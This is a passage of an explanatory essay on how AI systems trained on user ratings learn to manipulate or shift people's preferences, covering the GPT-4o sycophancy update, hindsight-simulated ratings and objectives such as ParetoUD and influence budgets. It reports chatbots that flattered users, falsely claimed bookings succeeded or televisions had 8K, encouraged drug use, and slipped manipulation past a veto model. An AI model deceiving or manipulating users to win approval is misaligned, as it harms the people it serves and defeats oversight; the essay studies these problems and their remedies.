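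Researchers tried two remedies. The first, mixing standard safety data into every round of training, did little to reduce the harm even when safety data made up 75 per cent of the training data. It did improve benchmark scores, which could give developers false confidence.

The second remedy was a *veto model*, another language model that removed harmful conversations from the training data. Williams and colleagues tried several versions, including one that followed a written list of principles. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best. In booking assistance, the chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had worked. Instead, it learned to earn a thumbs-up by talking users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather, and the veto model failed to catch this. In therapy talk, the veto model caught most of the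 obvious cases, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that remained.

No real people took part in these experiments, and Williams and colleagues concede that the action-advice setting is unrealistic. They argue that the simulated feedback is plausible for at least a minority of users, and the 2 per cent result requires no more than that. The conversations were only one or two steps long. When the researchers tried up to ten steps, training became unstable and harm did not increase much. The experiments are therefore good evidence that feedback training can lead models to exploit weaknesses people already have, but they provide little evidence about whether it would change people's preferences over months.

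### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI wrote that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable replies.

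That account fits the causal diagram, but it doesn't isolate the cause, because the update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and more recent data. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said each change had looked beneficial by itself. It did not publish a test of the thumbs signal alone.

The checks before release had a related weakness. OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their thumbs ratings, their choices between replies and how much they used ChatGPT. But if a chatbot has learned to please the people who rate it, their ratings can't independently show whether that is a problem. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before deployment and released the update because of the positive signals from users. It later called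 this the wrong decision and said it would add such tests.

In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction instead. This should help with flattery that users come to see through, just as a longer horizon discourages clickbait. It doesn't help when the influence leaves people satisfied, as it does with Bob.

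Training on one reply at a time does not necessarily remove the incentive to change users' preferences if the training target is long-term. Carroll and colleagues analyse a recommender that picks each video by how long it predicts the whole session will last, and that is repeatedly retrained on data from its own latest version. Each round improves the policy a little by this long-term measure. If the predictions are accurate enough, the recommender ends up with the same policy that reinforcement learning over the whole session would find. By the same argument, a chatbot repeatedly retrained on users' satisfaction a month later could learn to do whatever raises it, including changing what satisfies them. Carroll and colleagues caution that accurate predictions are hard to get in practice.

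More recent work suggests that chatbots still change their answers under slight pressure. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that asking "Are you sure?" changed answers in 4 to 11 per cent of cases, although the question contains no new information. The researchers attribute this to training on human feedback but could not examine the models' internals to check.

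### Ratings given with hindsight

A rating given straight after a conversation partly reflects what the user expects to happen next, and the chatbot can influence that expectation. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose asking for the rating after the user has seen the consequences. Because letting people suffer the results of bad advice would be costly and sometimes unethical, they use a language model to simulate the outcome, and call the method *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation*.

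Let $z^H$ be the user's state of mind after the conversation, $\theta^H$ her preferences, and EU the utility she can expect from a given state of the world s. Liang and colleagues compare two values:

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b^H(\cdot \mid z^H)}\big[EU(s, z^H; \theta^H)\big]$$

$$V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P^W(\cdot \mid z^W)}\big[EU(s, z^H; \theta^H)\big]$$

In the first, $s$ comes from the user's own beliefs $b^H$, which depend on what the chatbot told her. In the second, $s$ comes from a simulator with its own information $z^W$, which developers can keep separate from the conversation. The simulator may be wrong about the world, but the chatbot can't make it more wrong by misleading the user. The conversation still affects what the user decides to do, as good advice should.

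Liang and colleagues tested this with chatbots that advise people on shopping, restaurants and courses. In the shopping task, the chatbot can see the features of three products, but the user can't. The user has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. Her true utility is 0 if she buys nothing and −1 if the product fails the requirement. Otherwise it is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price she paid, so if she pays 500 dollars for a suitable product and the cheapest one costs 400, her utility is 0.8.

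As the chatbots trained on immediate ratings, user satisfaction rose while true utility fell, eventually below zero. One of these chatbots told a user that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. A buyer who believes this expects a utility of up to 1 but gets −1. The chatbot trained with hindsight correctly said that none of the televisions had 8K resolution.

A language model had simulated the users and the outcomes in training, so Liang and colleagues recruited 200 people to shop with the trained chatbots. Participants rated the service after deciding what to buy and again after buyers learned whether the product met the requirement. Buyers could then return the product.

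| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returns | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots' first ratings were almost the same, so a developer who collected only those would have had no reason to prefer either. The human study is better evidence than the training curves because it used real people, but it covered only ten shopping scenarios with simple requirements that anyone can check. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that one simulated outcome may not be enough when advice has consequences over many stages.

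Their formulas also keep $\theta^H$ the same before and after the conversation. Hindsight corrects a false belief about a television, but not a changed preference. Suppose a chatbot gets Bob to like conspiracy theories and then shows him a simulated month of them. Bob rates the month highly according to his final preferences, so in this case the method behaves like the final-reward objective.

*MONA* recommends nearly the opposite, that approval should depend on how sensible an action looks in advance. Judging by outcomes helps when the chatbot can mislead people about what will happen, but it hurts when the chatbot can change how people, or anything else that gives approval, will judge what happens. A designer worried about both could show the simulated outcome to somebody who had not taken part in the conversation, or to a model of the user's earlier preferences. The second option would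 bring back the problems of frozen preferences, such as Derek's unhappy life as a poet.

### Has anyone used these objectives in a deployed chatbot?

A limited search in late 2026, covering preprints posted since January 2025, found no developer that uses path-specific or decoupled feedback to train a deployed language model. This is weak evidence that none does, because companies don't publish all their training methods. But both methods are hard to apply to language models.

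A path-specific objective would score a reply by the rating a user would give it if a default reply had shaped her beliefs and mood instead. Reading the actual reply affects her, so developers would have to estimate that rating with a model of how people respond to text. Decoupled approval has a similar difficulty. It asks for feedback on an action the system didn't carry out, which is possible when a chatbot books flights or edits files. When the action is the reply itself, the user has to read it to rate it, so it can still influence her.

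Developers can ask someone other than the user to rate the reply. Williams and colleagues think paid raters are less exposed to manipulation than users, because the chatbot usually knows nothing about the person who will rate it. Training can still reward the chatbot for influencing raters with tactics that work on them in general, but it can't adapt those tactics to one person's weaknesses.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) describes a related approach that keeps the faulty feedback but labels it. For each training example, the developers tell the model in plain language how faithfully the feedback reflects what they want. In use, they tell it that a highly accurate monitor is checking its replies. In tests with feedback that rewarded bias in one setting and agreement with the user in another, the model behaved better in both settings than one trained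 directly on the same feedback. The method relies on the model learning to please the rater only when the label indicates that the rater is easy to please, and it leaves every path to the reward in place.

### Written rules against manipulation

Developers more often rely on written rules. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the GPT-4o update. Such a rule describes the conduct developers want, but it doesn't change what earns reward unless they build it into training.

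When they do, the rule becomes one signal among several. OpenAI lists agreement with the Model Spec among the things it considers when choosing reward signals, along with whether users like the replies. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a flattering reply gains 0.4 points from users' ratings and loses 0.5 from graders who apply the rule. If both signals have a weight of 1, the reply loses 0.1 points overall. If other changes reduce the rule's weight to 0.7, the reply gains 0.05. The rule can outweigh the incentive to flatter, but it doesn't remove it. An objective that removed the gain from flattery would not depend on these weights.

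Rule writers also have to anticipate the conduct they want to forbid. A ban on lying about bookings doesn't cover a remark about the weather in New York. On the other hand, a rule applies whether or not the chatbot gained by changing the user. In therapy talk, the user already wanted encouragement to take drugs when the conversation began. An objective that ignores changes in the user's preferences would still reward the chatbot for giving that encouragement, but a rule could forbid it.

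## What helpful influence do these designs rule out?

An objective that removes a system's incentive to change people usually also removes its incentive to help them change. If someone asks a therapy chatbot to encourage his drug use, a good therapist in its place would try to change what he wants. Teachers and coaches also change what people want, and people pay them to do it. Carroll and colleagues point out that helpful influence may be the main reason to build an AI tutor or a therapy chatbot.

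### A tutor and a reluctant student

Suppose a program chooses either a maths problem or a game for a student at each of ten steps. She initially scores a game at 1 and a problem at −2, but after five problems she would start to enjoy them and score each further one at 5.

An AI tutor trained on real-time reward gives a student ten maths problems rather than ten games, because the problems earn 5 × (−2) + 5 × 5 = 15 and the games earn 10. The student ends up enjoying maths. The rewards follow the same pattern as when a system turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, with a loss at first and a gain at every later step.

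The objectives that protect Bob lead the tutor to give this student games instead of problems. Ten problems are worth −20 by her starting preferences. A path-specific objective scores the tutor as if she will go on disliking problems whatever it sets, so each problem scores 3 points less than a game. The gap is the same for a myopic tutor, which gets no credit for what happens later.

Now suppose a schoolteacher instead gets her to like problems. The myopic tutor starts setting problems because she now scores them at 5. A path-specific tutor that starts again from her current preferences does the same. The tutor scored by her starting preferences keeps offering games, even though her preferences have changed.

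Carroll and colleagues also analyse a compromise, *natural shifts reward*, which scores each step by the preferences the person would probably have had by then without the system:

$$U_{NS} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \sum_{\theta} P(\theta_t = \theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\, R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

If school alone gave the student a 50 per cent chance of coming to enjoy maths by the sixth step, a problem would from then on score 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (−2) = 1.5 and a game 1, so the tutor would set problems. With a 40 per cent chance, a problem would score only 0.8, so the tutor would set games. The tutor can adapt to the change in her preferences that school would probably have caused, but it gets no credit for changing them further.

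### Giving every self a veto

To allow some influence without deciding which changes are good, Carroll and colleagues propose an objective they call *ParetoUD*. Let $EU_\theta(\pi)$ be the total reward expected from policy π if the preference state θ scores every step. A policy is *unambiguously desirable* (the "UD" in the name) if

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every reachable } \theta$$

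A preference state is reachable if at least one policy gives it a chance of occurring. Among the policies that pass, ParetoUD keeps those that are *Pareto efficient*, meaning no other passing policy is at least as good for every preference state and better for at least one. This procedure doesn't compare the size of one self's scores with another's, so it avoids the disputed assumption that 100 points mean the same to natural Bob and influenced Bob.

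Philosophers have debated similar tests for nudges. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if the person judges afterwards that it left her better off. Bob's conversion would pass this test. Richard Pettigrew proposed requiring the person's agreement both before and after the nudge, and ParetoUD extends his idea to policies that run over many steps.

ParetoUD works well for Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor would come to prefer whichever career they took up, but every possible Taylor agrees that staying undecided is the worst outcome. ParetoUD therefore rules out doing nothing and allows a system to encourage either career, but it doesn't determine which one.

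Unanimity can also protect people. In another example, a person rates being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. After the influence, she rates them at 25 and 20. Over three steps, a real-time system gets 0 + 20 + 25 = 45 by influencing her twice and then stopping, compared with 15 for leaving her alone. ParetoUD leaves her alone because she prefers that both before and after the influence.

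But a person's possible selves seldom agree so closely. By natural Bob's scores, ten steps of inaction are worth 100, and replacing one of them with a conspiracy post cuts the total to 90 − 100 = −10. He therefore vetoes every policy that includes a post. In the same way, the student who prefers games vetoes maths problems if she would get games without a tutor.

The test covers every state the system could reach, so a more powerful system faces more vetoes. If the tutor could humiliate the student until she hated all lessons, that version of her would be reachable and would veto lessons, even though a good tutor would never humiliate her.

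ParetoUD can also be too permissive, as one of Carroll and colleagues' examples suggests. A man wants to drink two units of water a day but always drinks one less than he aims for, so he drinks one. An AI system can make him more anxious about dehydration, so that he aims for three and drinks two. ParetoUD selects this policy, although his score at each moment falls from −1 to −5. Anxiety is part of his preference state, and each comparison holds that state fixed, so the anxiety counts equally against both policies and cancels out. Carroll and colleagues admit that the example is implausible, but it is easy to imagine a health coach that works by frightening people.

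### Four people and eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues work out what eight objectives would do in several such examples. In one, Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which leaves her energetic, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. When she is tired, she doesn't want to be nudged, but when she is energetic, she wants the trainer to nudge her even at times when she is tired and won't want it.

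Another objective, *privileged reward*, scores everything by the single preference state that the designers consider right, such as the preferences a person would have if she were fully informed and calm.

The table covers Bob, who starts out natural; Derek, who has always wanted to be a poet but would hate being one; a reader who trusts a news site; and Diana, who starts out tired. Carroll and colleagues mark behaviour they consider desirable with a tick, undesirable with a cross, and hard to assess with a question mark. They hedge some ticks (~✓) and invite readers to disagree.

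| Objective | Bob | Derek | Reader | Diana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Converted ✗ | Left alone ✓ | News, then clickbait at the last step ✓ | Nudged ? |
| Final | Converted ✗ | Pushed to write ✗ | News ✓ | Nudged ? |
| Initial | Left alone ✓ | Pushed to write ✗ | Clickbait ✗ | Left alone ~✓ |
| Natural shifts | Left alone ✓ | Pushed to write ✗ | Clickbait ✗ | Left alone ~✓ |
| Myopic | Left alone ✓ | Pushed to write ✗ | Clickbait while she trusts the site ✗ | Left alone ~✓ |
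| Privileged | Left alone ✓ or converted ✗ | Pushed to write ✗ or left alone ✓ | Clickbait ✗ or news ✓ | Left alone ~✓ or nudged ? |
| Constrained real-time | Left alone ✓ | Left alone ✓ | News ✓ | Left alone ~✓ |
| ParetoUD | Left alone ✓ | Left alone ✓ | News ✓ | Left alone ~✓ |

The privileged row has two results in each column because the result depends on which self the designers choose. Only ParetoUD and the constrained objective, which forbids any departure from the natural course of someone's preferences, have no crosses, and under both the system does nothing for anyone.

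Showing the reader news counts as doing nothing because Carroll and colleagues treat news as the site's default, a choice they call somewhat arbitrary. The choice matters because an objective that favours inaction can preserve a bad default. If the default were clickbait, the constrained objective would require the reader to become as disillusioned as clickbait would have made her. ParetoUD would also keep the clickbait, because a trusting reader scores it above news and would veto the switch.

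The results assume that the system chooses its whole plan at the start. If it instead makes a new plan at every step from the person's current preferences, Derek does better under the initial-reward objective. The system still pushes him to write, but it stops encouraging him once he hates doing it. Diana gains nothing, because the system leaves her alone when she's tired and nudges her only when she's already energetic.

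### The same numbers and opposite answers

Diana's example uses the same numbers as Bob's, with different labels. Tired Diana scores being left alone at 10 and a nudge at −100, the same scores natural Bob gives to being left alone and to a conspiracy post. Energetic Diana's scores match influenced Bob's. A nudge makes Diana energetic and inaction leaves her tired, just as a conspiracy post influences Bob and inaction returns him to his natural state.

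Any objective that uses only the scores and the way preferences change must therefore treat the two cases alike. Over ten steps, the same calculation leads a system optimizing real-time reward to convert Bob and nudge Diana. A system optimizing initial reward leaves both alone. Many people would want Bob left alone and Diana nudged, because energetic Diana seems a better judge of her own interests than tired Diana. If they are right, no objective of this kind can handle both cases correctly.

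Designers who knew which case they faced could choose natural Bob's preferences for one system and energetic Diana's for the other. The designers of a social media site can't do this so easily, because the site influences people's hobbies, travel plans and politics all at once.

The argument depends on the intuition about Diana, which Carroll and colleagues don't fully share. She may have good reason to want to be left in peace, and they hedge on her case in the table. The argument also depends on comparing the cases by their scores alone, which don't show that one case is about conspiracy theories and the other about exercise. Carroll and colleagues accept this but doubt that designers could record every morally relevant fact as a score. Different people's scores have no common scale, so two people in very different situations could honestly report the same ones.

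### Asking people how they want to change

In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) criticise frozen preferences, path-specific objectives and penalties for shifts that would not have happened without the system, because all three leave out what people think of their own preferences. Users welcome some of the changes a recommender causes, and to distinguish these from manipulation, they write, "causal analysis alone won't cut it."

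A *meta-preference* is a preference about a preference. For example, someone may enjoy a film but wish they didn't, or dislike exercise and dislike that about themselves. Ashton and Franklin distinguish these attitudes from wishes about future preferences; one of the two dislikes mushrooms but would like to come to like them. People also care about what causes their preferences to change. Someone who wants to drink more water might welcome a reminder but object to being frightened into it.

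The reward functions that Carroll and colleagues use score a step but not the change in the person that comes with it, and they suggest that future versions should let the score depend on that change. Suppose tired Diana wishes she were more active and adds 150 points to any step that leaves her energetic. A nudge then scores −100 + 150 = 50, which beats 10 for inaction. Natural Bob dreads becoming a conspiracy believer and takes off 150 points for any step that makes him one, so a conspiracy post scores −250. A system that scores steps by each person's starting preferences would then nudge Diana and would not show Bob the post.

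However, a system can influence meta-preferences too. Ashton and Franklin admit that a recommender could change what users want to want and then change their preferences with their approval. They don't know how easy this would be, but they cite evidence that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary ones. A fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy, although a serious illness might change that wish. But meta-preferences that are stable under ordinary events may still change when a system gains by changing them.

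Freezing the meta-preferences brings back lock-in. If Bob is already a proud believer when the developers ask, he may add 150 points for remaining one, which gives the system a stronger incentive to keep showing him the posts. According to Carroll and colleagues, the economist David George argued in 2001 that we can still judge whether a change is good for someone as long as her second-order preferences don't change in step with her first-order ones. Once influenced, Bob fails that condition, because he wants the posts even for times when he might lapse.

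Designers could combine the two approaches. They could treat meta-preferences as delicate, cut the paths from the system's actions to them, and reward only changes in ordinary preferences that satisfy the meta-preferences. This would remove the incentive to change what people want to want. The system could still change meta-preferences as a side effect, so the design would depend on them being as stable as Ashton and Franklin suggest.

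Ashton and Franklin also propose asking for consent. If a recommender could predict how an item would change a user, it could ask her first, much as film classifications warn viewers about a film's content. It could also report what it has inferred, such as a taste for 1970s musicals, and let her reject it. Consent works better for a single large change than for gradual drift, because a user has little reason to refuse any one of a thousand posts that each shift her views slightly. Her answer also depends on how the question is worded. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people favoured a medical treatment more when the same odds were presented as chances of survival instead of death. A system that writes its own consent questions and is rewarded when users agree has an incentive to find the most persuasive wording.

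### If values are partly made in the interaction

Psychologists who study choice have long argued that people often construct their preferences while answering a question or making a decision. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) applies this idea to recommenders, whose use helps shape what users prefer. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, start from the same idea to develop a theory of AI alignment. They describe preferences as layers, from passing wants through practical goals and commitments to abstract values, all of which can change through interaction.

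If they are right, a record of someone's preferences depends partly on when and how the developers asked, so there is no special reason to treat it, or a later record, as what she really wants. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) raises the same problem for AI systems that learn from people's moral judgements. Some participants' judgements may have shifted because they were still working out their views, in which case their later answers deserve more weight. Other changes might deserve to be ignored. Developers have to know why someone's judgement changed before they can decide which answer to use.

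A designer can still use a record as a safeguard without making it a target, by measuring how far a system has shifted someone's preferences and setting a limit. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) do something similar in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* with "safe shifts", which stay close to, for example, the changes users would undergo without interference.

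Kanwal and Tran turn this into an influence budget. Let π₀ be a baseline policy and d a measure of distance between preference states. The gap at step t is

$$\Delta_\theta(t) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)$$

The gap from the baseline must stay below a maximum at every step, and the sum of the gaps must not exceed a budget B. The baseline can be something other than inaction. For an educational system, Kanwal and Tran suggest using a human tutor as the baseline, which would let the program change students about as much as a teacher does.

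The formula counts lasting changes most heavily, which is awkward for teaching because those are the changes teachers hope for. Suppose an AI tutor raises a student's interest in maths by 2 points in the first week, a human tutor would have raised it by 1, and both changes last. The gap of 1 counts again every week, so it uses up a budget of 10 in ten weeks, even if the AI tutor changes nothing after the first week. A gap that disappears after a week uses only 1.

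Kanwal and Tran add other limits. One is that people should endorse the whole course of events, judged by the preferences they end up with. By itself, this test would approve Bob's conversion, as the final-reward objective does. Another limit, *epistemic integrity*, protects people better by forbidding a system from increasing the expected factual error in beliefs that shape their preferences. Conspiracy theories would usually break this rule and a nudge to exercise wouldn't, so it separates Bob from Diana using information that their scores leave out. But the rule covers only factual error, and a system can also change people by choosing which true facts to show them.

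They criticise ParetoUD for collapsing into inaction, which is fair in Bob's case but not in Taylor's, where inaction is ruled out. Their own proposal is an untested sketch that doesn't specify the baseline, the distance measure, the size of the budget or how to measure factual error. A limit on change can also preserve harm when someone's existing course includes addiction, discrimination or violence, and they concede that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate in those cases.

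### The case for caution

Defenders of indifference can accept that helpful influence exists. Farquhar and colleagues consider it safer for a system to have no incentive to influence people's preferences than to have an incentive to encourage the "right" kind. Encouraging the right kind would require ranking preferences, which their method was designed to avoid. They also compare some systems to judges, whom we ask to apply the law as it stands and ignore the political consequences. A recommender could similarly have a limited job and leave improving its users to others.

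How much people lose from this depends on who else influences them. A student whose program only offers games, and has no incentive to change her preferences, can still learn to like maths at school, but she may never do so if the program replaces the school. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the question from single users to populations, where the strength of alignment interacts with changing conditions and with how people are connected.

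Kanwal and Tran argue that the requirements should grow with a system's influence, so that a tool with small, temporary effects needs less protection than one that adapts to a person over a long period. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if no action would be unambiguously good for people, designers should ask whether to build the system at all. They remain cautiously optimistic because people help one another acceptably without a theory of which version of a person to serve.

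A system's purpose can partly settle which changes in preference its users want. Someone who enrols with a maths tutor or hires a fitness coach has already said which change she wants, unlike most users of a news site. Path-specific objectives can reflect this difference because the designers decide what counts as delicate. They could leave a student's interest in maths out of that category but include her political views and self-esteem. The tutor would then have an incentive to make her like maths, but no incentive to make her ashamed in order to do so. It could still shame her as a side effect of the quickest way to get her working, so the designers would have to restrict its methods as well.
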